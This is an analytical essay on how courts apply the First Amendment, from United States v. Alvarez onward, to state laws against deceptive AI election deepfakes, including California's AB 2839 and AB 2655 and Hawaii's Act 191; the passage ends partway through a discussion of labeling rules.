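# The First Amendment and deceptive AI election speech, from United States v. Alvarez onward

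## United States v. Alvarez and the constitutional status of lies

An election deepfake is a video, image or audio recording, made or altered with AI, in which a candidate or another real person appears to say or do something they did not. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people there answered the phone and heard what sounded like President Joe Biden urging them to skip the primary and save their vote for November. A political consultant had commissioned the call, and software had cloned Biden's voice. More than two dozen states now have laws about such fakes, beginning with Texas and California in 2019. Some ban deceptive fakes near an election, and others require a label. Opponents argue that these laws violate the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. Judges must therefore decide when, if ever,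 the government may punish someone for deceiving voters. They usually start from *United States v. Alvarez*, a 2012 Supreme Court decision about a man who lied about receiving a medal.

### The levels of scrutiny

How judges treat a law that affects speech depends first on whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its topic or message. A ban on false statements about candidates is content-based, unlike a limit on loudspeaker volume, because an official has to look at what the speaker said to know whether the ban covers it.

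A content-based law normally faces strict scrutiny. Judges presume that the law is invalid, and the government must prove that it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Few laws survive this test. Courts are suspicious of such laws because a government that can ban topics or messages can ban the ones that embarrass it. That risk is greatest for campaign speech, since the people who write and enforce the rules may have their own jobs at stake. Courts also place political speech at the core of what the First Amendment protects.

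Under intermediate scrutiny, which is milder than strict scrutiny, courts consider whether a law's harm to speech is out of proportion to its benefits, and the state has a real chance of winning. Rational-basis review is milder still, and judges applying it uphold almost any law. Much of the argument over deepfake laws is about which of these tests to use, and *Alvarez* is a large part of why the answer is unclear.

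### The false Medal of Honor

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez attended his first public meeting as a board member of a water district in Claremont, California. He introduced himself by falsely claiming to be a retired marine who had received the Congressional Medal of Honor in 1987. He had also said that he played hockey for the Detroit Red Wings and once married a starlet from Mexico, but only the medal claim was a crime. The Stolen Valor Act of 2005 made it a federal crime to falsely claim a military decoration, with a heavier penalty for the Medal of Honor. According to the syllabus of the Supreme Court's *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), Alvarez pleaded guilty but reserved his right to challenge the Act on appeal. A federal appeals court found the Act invalid, and the Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three.

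The six justices did not agree on the reason. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for himself, Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor. Those four formed a plurality, the largest group on the winning side but one vote short of a majority. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, reached the same result under a less strict test. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas.

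The government had asked the Court to hold that false statements get no First Amendment protection, and it quoted earlier decisions that seemed to say so. Kennedy (2012), in *United States v. Alvarez*, answered that all of those quotations came from cases about defamation, fraud or another legally recognized harm, and that the Court had never dealt with a law that "targets falsity and nothing more." Falsity was relevant in the earlier cases but not enough to decide them. Even a libel plaintiff, for example, may have to show that the speaker made the false statement knowingly or recklessly.

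On Kennedy's account, the government may punish speech for its content only in a few historic categories: incitement to imminent lawless action, obscenity, defamation, speech integral to criminal conduct, "fighting words," child pornography, fraud, true threats, and speech that presents a grave and imminent threat the government has the power to prevent. Lies as such are not one of these categories. The government pointed to laws against perjury, lying to federal officials, and impersonating them. Kennedy thought these laws were valid but did not think they established a general rule that lies are unprotected. He reasoned that perjury is punishable because it threatens the integrity of court judgments, not simply because it is false.

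Justice Kennedy worried that the power to punish lies would have no clear limit. The Stolen Valor Act applied to a whispered conversation at home as much as to a public meeting, whether or not the liar stood to gain anything. If Congress could criminalize lies about military medals, he reasoned, it could draw up an endless list of subjects on which lying is a crime. He invoked the Ministry of Truth from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

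Kennedy then applied what he called "exacting scrutiny" to the Act. Other decisions use that term for a milder test that applies to campaign-finance disclosure, but here it effectively meant strict scrutiny. Kennedy accepted that the government had a real interest in the honor of its medals, but found that it had no evidence that lies like Alvarez's lowered the public's regard for them. Nor had it shown why counterspeech, the answering of false speech with true speech, would not be enough. Once the lie came out, people ridiculed Alvarez online, the press reported it, and a fellow board member called on him to resign. The government could also take the less restrictive step of putting a database of Medal of Honor recipients online, where anyone could check a claim.

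This reasoning may not apply as well to elections. Alvarez's lie was very easy to expose because a complete list of medal holders can exist, and nothing irreversible was about to happen. No such list exists of everything a candidate has said, and a fake released the night before a vote may leave no time for a response. Kennedy quoted Justice Louis Brandeis's 1927 defense of "more speech," but that passage begins with the condition "If there be time." Defenders of deepfake laws rely heavily on this difference, and the argument over less restrictive means became central when California's ban reached court.

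### Breyer's middle course and Alito's dissent

In his concurrence, Breyer argued that false statements of fact deserve some protection, though less than true ones. Lies can spare embarrassment, protect privacy or stop a panic. The threat of prosecution can also frighten honest speakers who are unsure of their facts, and a government with a general power to prosecute falsehood can use it selectively against people it dislikes. But Breyer also examined the many false-speech laws that nobody thinks unconstitutional and found that nearly all are narrow. They require proof of specific harm to an identifiable victim, or they cover only settings where a lie is especially likely to do tangible damage. His closest comparison was trademark law, which typically requires proof that buyers are likely to be confused.

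The Stolen Valor Act had no such limit, so it failed intermediate scrutiny. But Breyer suggested that Congress could try again with a law that required proof of specific harm, or at least materiality, or that covered only the lies most likely to hurt someone.

Both sides of the deepfake dispute can use what Justice Breyer said about political lies in his concurrence. He wrote that a political lie is more likely than most to change behavior, since it may move votes, but that prosecuting one is also unusually dangerous, since the prosecution may change the election result. He conceded that narrowing a statute enough to work in that setting would not always be easy, and added that more accurate information will normally counteract the lie.

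Alito would have upheld the Act. False claims to medals were common. In a single year, more than 600 Virginia residents had falsely claimed the Medal of Honor, and about a third of the 333 top awards listed in the online *Who's Who* could not be substantiated. He compared the effect to that of counterfeit luxury goods, which weaken the signal sent by real ones. The Act covered only knowing lies about hard facts within the speaker's own knowledge, and Alvarez's own lawyer had conceded at argument that it would chill no truthful speech.

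The dissent gives weak support to a law against campaign lies. Alito made an exception for "broad areas" where punishing falsehood would endanger true speech, and he named philosophy, religion, history, the social sciences, the arts and "other matters of public concern." In those areas, he wrote, it is "perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter of truth." Claims about a candidate's record look much like matters of public concern. Breyer accepted the same concern about endangering true speech and said that such laws had in many contexts called for strict scrutiny. In *When Are Lies Constitutionally Protected?* (2022), the law professor Eugene Volokh counts five justices for this position and thinks the other four would probably have joined them.

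### A decision without a majority

No opinion in *Alvarez* had five votes, so lower courts had to work out what the case requires. Under *Marks v. United States* (1977), the holding of a divided Court may be the position of the justices who concurred on the narrowest grounds. That points to Breyer's concurrence, which applied intermediate scrutiny. A state defending a law against deceptive speech can therefore argue for this more lenient test. Its opponents reply that *Alvarez* was not about politics and that political speech gets strict scrutiny anyway.

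In 2013 Congress responded by passing a new Stolen Valor Act. According to Hudson's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Alvarez (2012)*, the act makes it a crime to lie about military service with intent to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit. That brings the offense close to fraud, one of Kennedy's historic categories, and adds the kind of limit that Breyer had found lacking. Legislators cannot as easily write the same limit into election laws, because people who lie in campaigns usually hope to gain votes, and courts have no settled way of treating a vote as stolen property. Volokh notes, however, that a candidate who lies is, in a sense, trying to get a paying job by deceit.

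### Four laws against campaign lies

Between 2014 and 2023, four appellate courts considered state laws that punished false statements in campaigns, and all four ruled against the state. None of the cases involved AI, but they matter because deepfake laws restrict much the same kind of speech, made with newer technology.

Minnesota's law came first, and made it a gross misdemeanor to take part in paid political advertising or campaign material about a ballot question that the speaker knew to be false, or published with reckless disregard for whether it was. Two groups that campaigned against school-funding measures sued. The trial judge accepted the *Marks* argument for intermediate scrutiny, but upheld the law on the ground that it would pass even strict scrutiny. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed. Beam (2014), in *281 Care Committee, et al v. Ross Arneson,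 et al*, reasoned that *Alvarez* did not settle which test to use, because the Stolen Valor Act, unlike Minnesota's law, had not regulated political speech. The court applied strict scrutiny and held that the law was not narrow enough to survive it.

Much of the problem came from the enforcement process. In Minnesota, almost anyone could file a complaint, which led to hearings before an administrative judge and could end in a civil penalty of up to $5,000 or a referral to prosecutors. Whatever the final verdict, a rival campaign could time a complaint to tie up its opponents in the last weeks of a race.

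In Massachusetts in 2014, a political action committee mailed brochures attacking Brian Mannal, a state legislator who had sponsored a bill to notify poor sex offenders of their right to a public defender at certain hearings. The brochures accused him of putting criminals and his own interest above families. Mannal had once been a public defender but had never represented anyone at those hearings. About two weeks before the election, according to the Boston Bar Association's *SJC Declines an Invitation to Mischief on Political Speech*, he filed a criminal complaint against the committee's treasurer, Melissa Lucas. He won the election by 205 votes. The complaint was heard on December 18, more than a month after the polls closed, and a clerk-magistrate then charged Lucas with two counts.

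So the law had corrected nothing before the vote, and Lucas now faced prosecution for a brochure whose main charge was arguably an opinion. The state's highest court unanimously struck down the law. Cordy (2015), in *Commonwealth v. Lucas*, rested the decision on the free-speech clause of the Massachusetts constitution, so it is not a First Amendment ruling, though the court used the same reasoning and again applied strict scrutiny. The court stressed that fact and opinion are hard to tell apart quickly, and that checking even a claim about how a candidate voted may take a long study of legislative history, and it pointed to counterspeech as the remedy.

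Minnesota modeled its procedure on Ohio's. Ohio's law prohibited false statements about a candidate's voting record and, in a catch-all clause, any knowingly or recklessly false statement about a candidate that was designed to affect the election. A first offense could bring six months in prison or a $5,000 fine. In 2010 the anti-abortion group Susan B. Anthony List accused Congressman Steven Driehaus of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion" because he had voted for the Affordable Care Act. Driehaus complained to the state elections commission, and a panel found probable cause that the group had broken the law. Whether the accusation was false depends on how one reads a long and complicated statute, and the Massachusetts court thought officials should not decide that kind of question shortly before an election.

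The Supreme Court took up the dispute in 2014, but only to decide whether the group could sue. It held unanimously that it could. A complaint and the proceedings that follow are a burden even on speakers who intend to tell the truth. Two years later the opinion in the Sixth Circuit's *SBA List v. Driehaus* (2016) disposed of the law itself. The same court had upheld it in 1991, and the judges now concluded that *Alvarez* had overtaken that decision. Under strict scrutiny they accepted that Ohio had a compelling interest in honest elections, then found the law badly fitted to it:

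- The commission might not rule until after the election.
- Nothing screened out frivolous complaints.
- The law covered false statements too trivial to matter to voters.
- It reached businesses that merely carried the message, such as a billboard company.

A carefully drafted deepfake statute can avoid some of these faults, for example by requiring that the fake be material or by exempting broadcasters. The timing problem is harder to solve through drafting.

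The Fourth Circuit's decision in *Grimmett v. Freeman* rested on a different ground. In the 2020 race for attorney general of North Carolina, an advertisement accused Jim O'Neill, a prosecutor and one of the candidates, of leaving 1,500 rape kits on a shelf. A committee that supported him filed a complaint under a state law against "derogatory reports" about candidates. The law applied to anyone who published such a report knowing it to be false "or in reckless disregard of its truth or falsity." Read literally, that covers a true statement by a speaker who did not bother to check it. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.C. Ban on Criminal Libel of Candidates Likely Unconstitutional, Fourth Circuit Holds*, the judges held that the law appeared to criminalize some true statements, which the First Amendment does not permit even in a libel law.

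The *Grimmett* court also found a defect that would remain even if the law punished only lies. The law protected only candidates, so a speaker could lie freely about a celebrity, a private citizen or an official who was not running. The court called this "textbook content discrimination," as quoted in the ABA Journal. The case was at an early stage, and the court ruled that the challengers would probably win. A state might defend a deepfake law by arguing that a malicious fake is a form of defamation and so falls within a historic exception to First Amendment protection. *Grimmett* suggests that even then the state cannot single out defamation of candidates for punishment.

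### Lies about candidates and lies about voting

Volokh's theory is that whether courts tolerate a law against lying depends on who else is available to find the truth. When someone falsely accuses a private citizen of a crime, few people besides the victim will bother to investigate, so the legal system has to. In a campaign, the opponent has a strong incentive to expose a lie, and journalists often help. Judges, prosecutors and jurors may themselves be partisan. Volokh grants that lies told late in a campaign leave little time for an answer, and he thinks a court might uphold a law limited to, say, the last three days before an election. He tentatively prefers to leave campaign lies to rebuttal, as "the least bad of a bad set of options."

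He sees a stronger case for punishing lies about when, where and how to vote, and about who is eligible. Legislatures can define these lies narrowly, and the facts are easy to check. The lies also tend to come too late for election officials to undo the damage. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), a case about political clothing at polling places, the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that a state may prohibit "messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures." The remark was not necessary to the decision, so it does not bind lower courts. Volokh also cautions that polling places are a special setting where the government has more control over speech than elsewhere.

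Jokes make it harder to tell which false statements the law can punish. Federal prosecutors charged Douglass Mackey over 2016 campaign memes with false instructions for Hillary Clinton's supporters to vote by text message. A jury convicted him in 2023. An appeals court reversed the conviction in 2025 because the evidence did not show that he had joined a conspiracy, and it did not decide whether the First Amendment protected the memes.

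The New Hampshire call is also a borderline case. It told people to save their vote for November, which implied that voting in the primary would use that vote up, a false claim about procedure. A fake video in which a candidate confesses to taking bribes makes no claim about procedure. To punish it, a state has to overcome the reasoning of the four campaign-lie cases or persuade a court that attributing invented words to someone is a different kind of lie from misdescribing their record. The second argument has some support, because lower courts have generally let states punish lies to voters about who wrote or endorsed campaign material, although Volokh wonders whether *Alvarez* has undermined those decisions as well.

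## California's ban and the test of less restrictive means

The California case began with an AI-made video, while the four campaign-lie cases were about mailers and advertisements that misdescribed someone's record. On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr. Reagan, posted a clip titled "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY." In it, an imitation of Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire." Elon Musk shared the clip on X the same day, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Two days later, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that manipulating a voice in an ad like this one should be illegal and promised to sign a bill within weeks.

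Newsom signed two bills on September 17, and Kohls sued the same day. AB 2839 applied to people who distribute election deepfakes, and AB 2655 applied to the large online platforms that host them. Newsom's post made it easy for opponents to present both laws as an attempt to silence one joke, although the legislature had been working on AB 2655 since February.

### What AB 2839 prohibited

AB 2839 barred anyone from knowingly distributing, "with malice," an election communication that contained materially deceptive content. The statute defined this as audio or visual media, digitally created or modified, that a reasonable person would wrongly take for an authentic record. It covered fakes of three kinds:

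- a candidate saying or doing something they did not, if the fake was reasonably likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects;
- an elected official or an elections official doing the same, if the fake was reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in an election result;
- a voting machine, ballot or voting site, under the same condition about confidence.

The ban started 120 days before any California election. For most fakes it continued until 60 days afterward, though not for fakes of candidates.

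Candidates, election officials, the state and anyone who received the fake could sue. A recipient could ask a court to stop its distribution and could claim damages and legal fees, even from someone who had only reposted it. Broadcasters and websites did not have to pay damages. The law exempted labeled satire and labeled fakes that candidates posted of themselves.

### The October 2024 injunction

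Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked almost all of the law with a preliminary injunction on October 2, fifteen days after Kohls sued. Such an injunction suspends a law while the case goes on if the challenger is likely to win. California had argued that AB 2839 punished only knowing falsehoods that do tangible harm, and that *Alvarez* leaves room for such laws. Mendez answered in his *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) that the harms the *Alvarez* plurality had in mind were ones the law already recognized, such as invasion of privacy, and did not include damage to "electoral integrity."

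He also relied on *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 decision that limits libel suits by public officials, for the rule that the First Amendment protects even deliberate lies about the government. *Sullivan* supports this reasoning less than the order suggests when the fake shows a particular candidate, because it still lets an official win a libel suit over a defamatory statement that the speaker knew was false.

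Mendez accepted that California had a strong interest in fair elections but thought counterspeech would serve that interest with less harm to speech. He quoted the same Brandeis passage as Kennedy but did not consider whether a candidate would have time to answer. He called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel." He left in force only the provision requiring spoken disclosures in audio-only material at the beginning, at the end and every two minutes in between.

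### The August 2025 judgment

The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer who shares political memes, then joined the case. Both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. Mendez ruled for the challengers on August 29, 2025. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) gives much fuller reasons than the injunction did.

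He found that AB 2839 was content-based because it applied only to speech about candidates, officials and the voting process. It also discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. Finally, it treated speakers differently. Candidates who posted labeled fakes of themselves and broadcasters who aired fakes with a disclaimer faced easier rules than Kohls did. California agreed that strict scrutiny applied to a content-based limit on political speech.

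The finding on viewpoint makes such a law hard to draft. California had included a harm requirement of the kind Breyer recommended in *Alvarez*. But in an election, harm to a candidate means that voters think worse of them, so a law limited to harmful fakes bans only negative ones. The legislature could instead ban every realistic fake of a candidate, flattering or not. That would remove the viewpoint bias but would also cover many harmless fakes, making the law harder to defend as the least restrictive means.

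California tried to avoid the problem by comparing AB 2839 to laws against defamation and fraud, two of the historic exceptions to First Amendment protection. Mendez thought the law went well beyond both:

- Defamation law deals with harm to reputation. AB 2839 also covered harm to "electoral prospects," and it was enough that harm was likely.
- Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie or that it injured them. AB 2839 required neither, and an intent to deceive was not enough to fill the gap.
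- In both areas the person who sues is normally the person who was hurt. AB 2839 let almost anyone sue, and Mendez saw a real risk of malicious lawsuits, the same danger that had troubled judges in Minnesota and Ohio.

Mendez did hold that California's interest was compelling, since the Supreme Court has long accepted that states may protect the integrity of elections and shield voters from confusion. He cited the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire and expert evidence that deepfakes can confuse people into not voting and weaken trust in the result.

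### Which alternatives were less restrictive

California lost on the means it had chosen, because it had not shown that milder measures would fail. Mendez noted that people whom a fake injures can already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. He then described ways in which California might have written a narrower law:

- It could cover only false speech that causes a harm the law already recognizes, such as actual interference with voters, coercion or intimidation.
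- It could cover only claims that are demonstrably false, such as a wrong date, place or method of voting. Here he cited Volokh's distinction between lies about procedure and lies about candidates.
- It could let only candidates sue, and only if unprotected false speech had actually harmed them.

The state could also leave speech alone and pay for public education about AI, set up committees on deceptive election content, or encourage fact-checking.

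Some of these suggestions would not achieve California's aim. A law about voting procedure would not cover a fake confession to bribery. A defamation suit could address one, but it would probably end long after the election, and damages would not change the result. Mendez did not explain how a candidate could use the existing remedies in the last days of a campaign.

He relied on the evidence on fact-checking to answer the timing problem. California's position was also weakened by the length of the ban, which applied under AB 2839 for four months before an election. A candidate has plenty of time to answer a fake that appears three months before the vote, so the argument that counterspeech comes too late justifies only the last part of that period. Volokh's tentative suggestion of a law limited to the final three days fits that argument much better.

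California's last defense relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a social media regulation case in which the Supreme Court held that a court should not strike down a whole law unless its invalid uses outweigh its valid ones. Some of the speech AB 2839 covered was defamatory or fraudulent, and the state could lawfully punish that speech. Mendez replied that a law that discriminates by viewpoint on its face does so in every application, so a few lawful uses could not save it.

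### Vagueness

Mendez also found AB 2839 too vague to satisfy the Fourteenth Amendment, which requires a law to tell people clearly what it prohibits. He gave the example of a satirical AI video in which a candidate calls for open borders. It might please the candidate's supporters and anger everyone else, so whether it "harms" the candidate depends on who watches it. He also cited the hearing, where the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris video, although California had argued a year earlier that a voter could have taken it for real.

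Courts do apply some standards that depend on an audience's reaction, such as the trademark test Breyer mentioned in *Alvarez*. But it is easier to judge whether people will mistake a fake for a real recording than how it will affect their votes. The vagueness ruling is therefore a bigger problem for the phrase "electoral prospects" than for the definition of a deepfake.

The final order prohibits California's attorney general and secretary of state from enforcing AB 2839 against the named plaintiffs. Its terms do not protect other speakers, although any of them could make the same arguments in their own case.

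### What the experts said about counterspeech

The state's expert testified that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for a government to counteract. John Ayers, an expert for the challengers, pointed to Grok, X's chatbot, and Community Notes, which lets X users write corrections that appear beneath posts. He called them "scalable solutions" that were already coming into use. Mendez concluded that California had no substantial evidence that such tools could not work.

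That conclusion depends heavily on California having the burden of proof. A scalable, widely used tool may still attach its correction after most people have seen the fake. California needed evidence of how often that happens to defeat the counterspeech argument, and Mendez did not find it in the record. If the challengers had carried the burden, the same record might not have been enough for them to win.

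The challengers used more of this expert evidence in the litigation over AB 2655. The *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026), filed by the video platform Rumble, The Babylon Bee and their fellow plaintiffs, cites Christopher Lucas, who researches the effects of deepfakes. He testified that studies comparing deepfakes with false text find small or statistically insignificant effects on people's beliefs and political attitudes. He recommended teaching people about politics and how to judge sources. By the challengers' account, the state's expert agreed that media literacy helps people identify deepfakes and objected only that it would take a large investment. The challengers replied that the First Amendment does not let a state sacrifice speech for efficiency.

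Lucas and Ayers also argued that a ban could backfire. Lucas thought it might give voters a false sense of security, since no ban can catch every fake. Ayers warned that suppressing material can make it more attractive, and that people cannot learn from the debunking of something they never see. These are reasons for caution, but they apply less to a robocall on the eve of a vote, when there may be no public discussion for a ban to interrupt.

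A federal judge in Hawaii also blocked that state's deepfake law on January 30, 2026. According to Rumble and The Babylon Bee, the court found counterspeech to be a "viable, less restrictive alternative."

### Whether there is a proven problem

Opponents of deepfake laws often say that nobody has demonstrated the danger legislators are responding to. In their 2026 brief, the challengers argued that neither California nor its expert had cited a single instance of a deepfake deceiving a voter, in California or anywhere else. But Mendez, writing about AB 2839 the year before, had said that the legislature pointed to real examples of deepfakes that deceived voters, and he named the New Hampshire calls.

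The calls are good evidence that someone tried to mislead voters, which is enough to show that the danger is real, but they are weaker evidence that the attempt worked. We can't tell from the number of calls how many people believed the message or skipped the primary because of it. The state's expert acknowledged that research on how political deepfakes affect viewers is limited, and that their effects on trust in elections are "understudied."

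Lucas's findings do not close the gap either. A small average effect across a study does not rule out a large effect from one convincing fake released at the right moment in a close race. His comparison with text raises a different problem. If a written lie persuades people about as well as a fake video, a state has to explain why it punishes only the video.

The challengers and Mendez disagree about how much proof a state needs. The challengers want the state to show the "direct causal link" between lie and harm that Kennedy demanded in *Alvarez*. Mendez found the state's interest compelling because deepfakes "pose a risk" to elections. AB 2839 failed anyway, but the disagreement could decide whether a better-drafted law survives.

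### A forged recording and an ordinary lie

California's most promising argument was that AB 2839 regulated only material falsely presented as a record of real events, not opinions or accusations. The law professor Marc Jonathan Blitz had offered a theoretical basis for this argument in 2020, reasoning that a forged recording differs from an ordinary lie. Someone who hears a politician accuse a rival of corruption knows that the accusation is only the politician's word, and can discount it. A fake recording of the rival taking a bribe looks like independent evidence that a voter would use to check the accusation.

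The distinction also answers part of the worry about making the state an arbiter of truth. Whether the Affordable Care Act funded abortion is a matter of interpretation, whereas whether Harris spoke the words in the video is a matter of fact. But it is not always easy to establish whether someone said something. The person depicted may be the only one able to say that a private conversation never took place, and a politician caught on a real recording has a strong incentive to call it fake. Lucas made a related point, testifying that political events often lack any "verifiable ground truth."

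His research also challenges Blitz's theory. If recordings have a special power to convince, fake video should persuade people much better than false text does, but Lucas describes the advantage as modest at best. A defender of the theory could reply that forgery is wrong because it corrupts evidence, whatever its average effect on opinion, but that reply does not give courts the proof of a problem that strict scrutiny requires.

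*Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025), from a privacy group known as EPIC, backed the state. Mendez reports that it compared AB 2839 to laws against impersonating government officials and against using a person's likeness without permission. Kennedy had treated impersonation laws as valid, and a cloned voice is closer to impersonation than to a false claim about a voting record. But EPIC conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly." The law's ban on fake images of ballots and voting machines, for example, had nothing to do with impersonation. A law confined to imitations of real people would fit EPIC's comparison better, although a judge could still object, as the *Grimmett* court did, if it protected only candidates.

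### The platform law and the appeal

AB 2655 failed for a different reason. It applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. When a user reported a deceptive fake, the platform had to reply within 36 hours and remove or label the fake within 72 hours if it met the law's conditions. Candidates, officials and government lawyers could ask a court to order a platform to comply.

Mendez ruled from the bench on August 5, 2025, that this conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. Section 230 bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what its users post, and it overrides state laws that do so. Removing a post is something a publisher does, and Mendez thought labeling one was similar to editing it. A state that penalizes a platform for failing to do either is therefore holding it liable as a publisher.

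California argues on appeal that AB 2655 leaves a platform no editorial choice, so the law merely requires it to obey a statute. *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) replies that taking away that choice is exactly what Section 230 prevents, and that under California's theory a state could escape Section 230 by passing a statute. FIRE and TechFreedom (2026), a free-speech group and a technology policy group, also argue that Section 230 defeats AB 2655.

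One First Amendment objection to AB 2655 is that platforms would remove too much speech to protect themselves, since the law set no penalty for doing so. At least 866 people would count as candidates in 2026, and a platform would have to find out what each of them had really said. According to Rumble and The Babylon Bee, the American Civil Liberties Union warned legislators that platforms vetting millions of posts would "aggressively censor" speech out of caution, including speech by candidates.

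Mendez did not have to decide those objections. In the *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), the state agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service that Section 230 covers, and the judge did not rule on the constitutional claims. The agreement ends if an appeals court vacates his ruling on the law.

California appealed that ruling to the Ninth Circuit (No. 25-6138), and the appeal concerns only AB 2655. The challengers filed their briefs in March 2026, and the court appears not to have ruled by early December. Rumble and the other plaintiffs argue in the alternative that AB 2655 violates the First Amendment, but the court can decide the appeal on Section 230 alone. California did not appeal the judgment on AB 2839, so Mendez's reasoning about the ban is the view of a single trial judge, which other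 courts may find persuasive but do not have to follow.

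## Satire in the Hawaii and Minnesota cases

Parody works by resembling what it mocks. A fake campaign ad is funny partly because it sounds like a real one, and AI has made close imitation easy. A law against convincing fakes may therefore restrict comedians as well as people trying to deceive voters.

California exempted satire only if it carried a label. Hawaii had no exemption for satire, but a label would protect any fake from liability. Minnesota has neither a satire exemption nor a safe harbor for labels, and relies instead on its definition of a deepfake, which covers only material that a reasonable person would believe. California and Hawaii also had a reasonable-person test, so in all three states someone could argue that the law did not apply to an obvious joke. In Hawaii and Minnesota, the state itself made this argument, because a satirist whose jokes fool nobody has little to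 fear from the law and so may lack standing to challenge it.

### Act 191 and the planned posts

Hawaii's Act 191, passed in 2024, barred people from recklessly distributing "materially deceptive media" in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or of changing how people vote. The ban ran from the first working day of February in each even-numbered year through the general election, a period of about nine months. It covered an item that met four conditions:

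- It was an "advertisement," which meant almost any communication, apart from things like bumper stickers, that took a side on a candidate or ballot question.
- It showed someone saying or doing something they had not said or done.
- It would make a reasonable viewer or listener believe that they had.
- Someone had made it with AI or other "digital technology."

A first offense was a petty misdemeanor, and a second within five years was a misdemeanor. Intent to cause violence or bodily harm made the offense a felony. The state's Campaign Spending Commission could also impose fines. The person depicted and any organization representing voters whom the fake was likely to deceive could sue for damages. A candidate who was likely to be injured could ask a court to stop the distribution.

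The Babylon Bee, which also sued California, challenged the Act in June 2025 together with Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident with about 7,500 Facebook followers. O'Brien wanted to post an AI-generated image of President Donald Trump endorsing Governor Josh Green for reelection. In other images she planned, Green would hold a sign reading "Free speech is cancelled" or "Satire and parody require labels." The Bee planned jokes about Hawaii's candidates like those it had published about national politicians. Neither was willing to add the label, and O'Brien said she would withhold her images rather than risk liability.

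### Whether anyone would believe the joke

Hawaii first argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the real injury or credible threat of injury that a plaintiff must show before a court rules on the merits. The state said The Bee and O'Brien had nothing to fear from the Act because it did not mention satire, and satire by its nature fools no reasonable viewer.

Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii rejected this argument in *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on January 30, three days before that year's ban was due to start. People had mistaken the Bee's articles for real news, fact-checkers had examined them, and critics had denounced them as misinformation. O'Brien's images looked remarkably like Green. Park found no express or implied exception for satire in the Act.

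Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Park also noted that some of the Bee's headlines had later come true, but that shows only that the Bee had predicted some events correctly. The fact that some readers believed a joke does not prove that a reasonable reader would. But under the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in the Susan B. Anthony List case, it was enough that the law "arguably" prohibited what the plaintiffs planned to do. Park had to decide only whether O'Brien had good reason to worry, not whether a jury would convict O'Brien.

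The state never promised not to prosecute, and Park counted this as evidence of a credible threat. Park added that even if prosecutors left the plaintiffs alone, candidates and voter organizations could still sue them.

### Speakers, viewpoints and overbreadth

Hawaii conceded that Act 191 regulated speech by subject, which made it content-based. Park found that the act also discriminated among speakers. Broadcasters, cable operators and satellite providers were exempt unless they had helped to create the fake, so a television station could air someone else's unlabeled fake that O'Brien could not text to a friend. Internet services were exempt unless they knew of the deception and intended it.

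Whether the Act discriminated by viewpoint was a harder question. California's ban covered only fakes that hurt a candidate, but Hawaii's also covered fakes that might change how people voted, in either direction. Park accepted that the Act did not discriminate by viewpoint on its face, but thought it probably would in effect, because no candidate will sue over a fake that helps them. But if a fake endorsement wins votes for one candidate, an opponent who is likely to lose votes could sue under the Act. Park made her point about viewpoint in a footnote, and her ruling did not depend on it, since the discrimination by content and speaker was enough to trigger strict scrutiny.

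The Act failed that test for much the same reasons as AB 2839. Hawaii had not shown that counterspeech, public education and existing laws would be inadequate. For example, it already had a statute against knowingly publishing false information about the time, place or means of voting. Park also found the Act too vague, because speakers had to guess how likely a post was to change votes, and officials could make the same guess according to their own biases.

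Park then considered whether the Act was overbroad, meaning it restricted too much protected speech compared with the speech the state could lawfully punish. The plaintiffs had brought both a facial challenge, which attacks a law as a whole, and an as-applied challenge, which attacks its use against a particular speaker. Under *Moody v. NetChoice*, a court hearing a facial challenge first determines everything the law covers, then weighs the unconstitutional uses against the constitutional ones. Hawaii argued that only this test mattered and that the Act passed it because much of the speech it restricted was defamation.

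In California, Judge Mendez had skipped the comparison because he found that AB 2839 discriminated by viewpoint on its face. Park was less sure that a court could skip it for a law that discriminated only by content and speaker, so she made the comparison as a precaution. She noted that the Act did not define "digital technology," which might include any edit to a photograph. The state's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the Act applied even to a private message seen by one person. Her list of protected speech that the Act covered included satire, parody, political commentary and posts that referred to a candidate only by implication. She concluded that the Act's unlawful applications would consistently outweigh its lawful ones.

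The concession about private messages strongly supports that conclusion. The point about minor edits is less convincing, because brightening a photograph does not make anyone appear to do something they did not do, so it would not meet the Act's other conditions. Park also did not estimate how many realistic, unlabeled fakes would be satire and how many would be defamatory or fraudulent. That would be hard to estimate, but the comparison depends on it.

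### What a label does to a meme

Act 191's safe harbor required a label stating that someone had manipulated the item by technical means and that it showed something that did not happen. In a video, the label had to stay on screen throughout. In an image, its letters had to be at least as large as the largest text already there. A fake made from an existing photo or recording also had to direct viewers to the original source.

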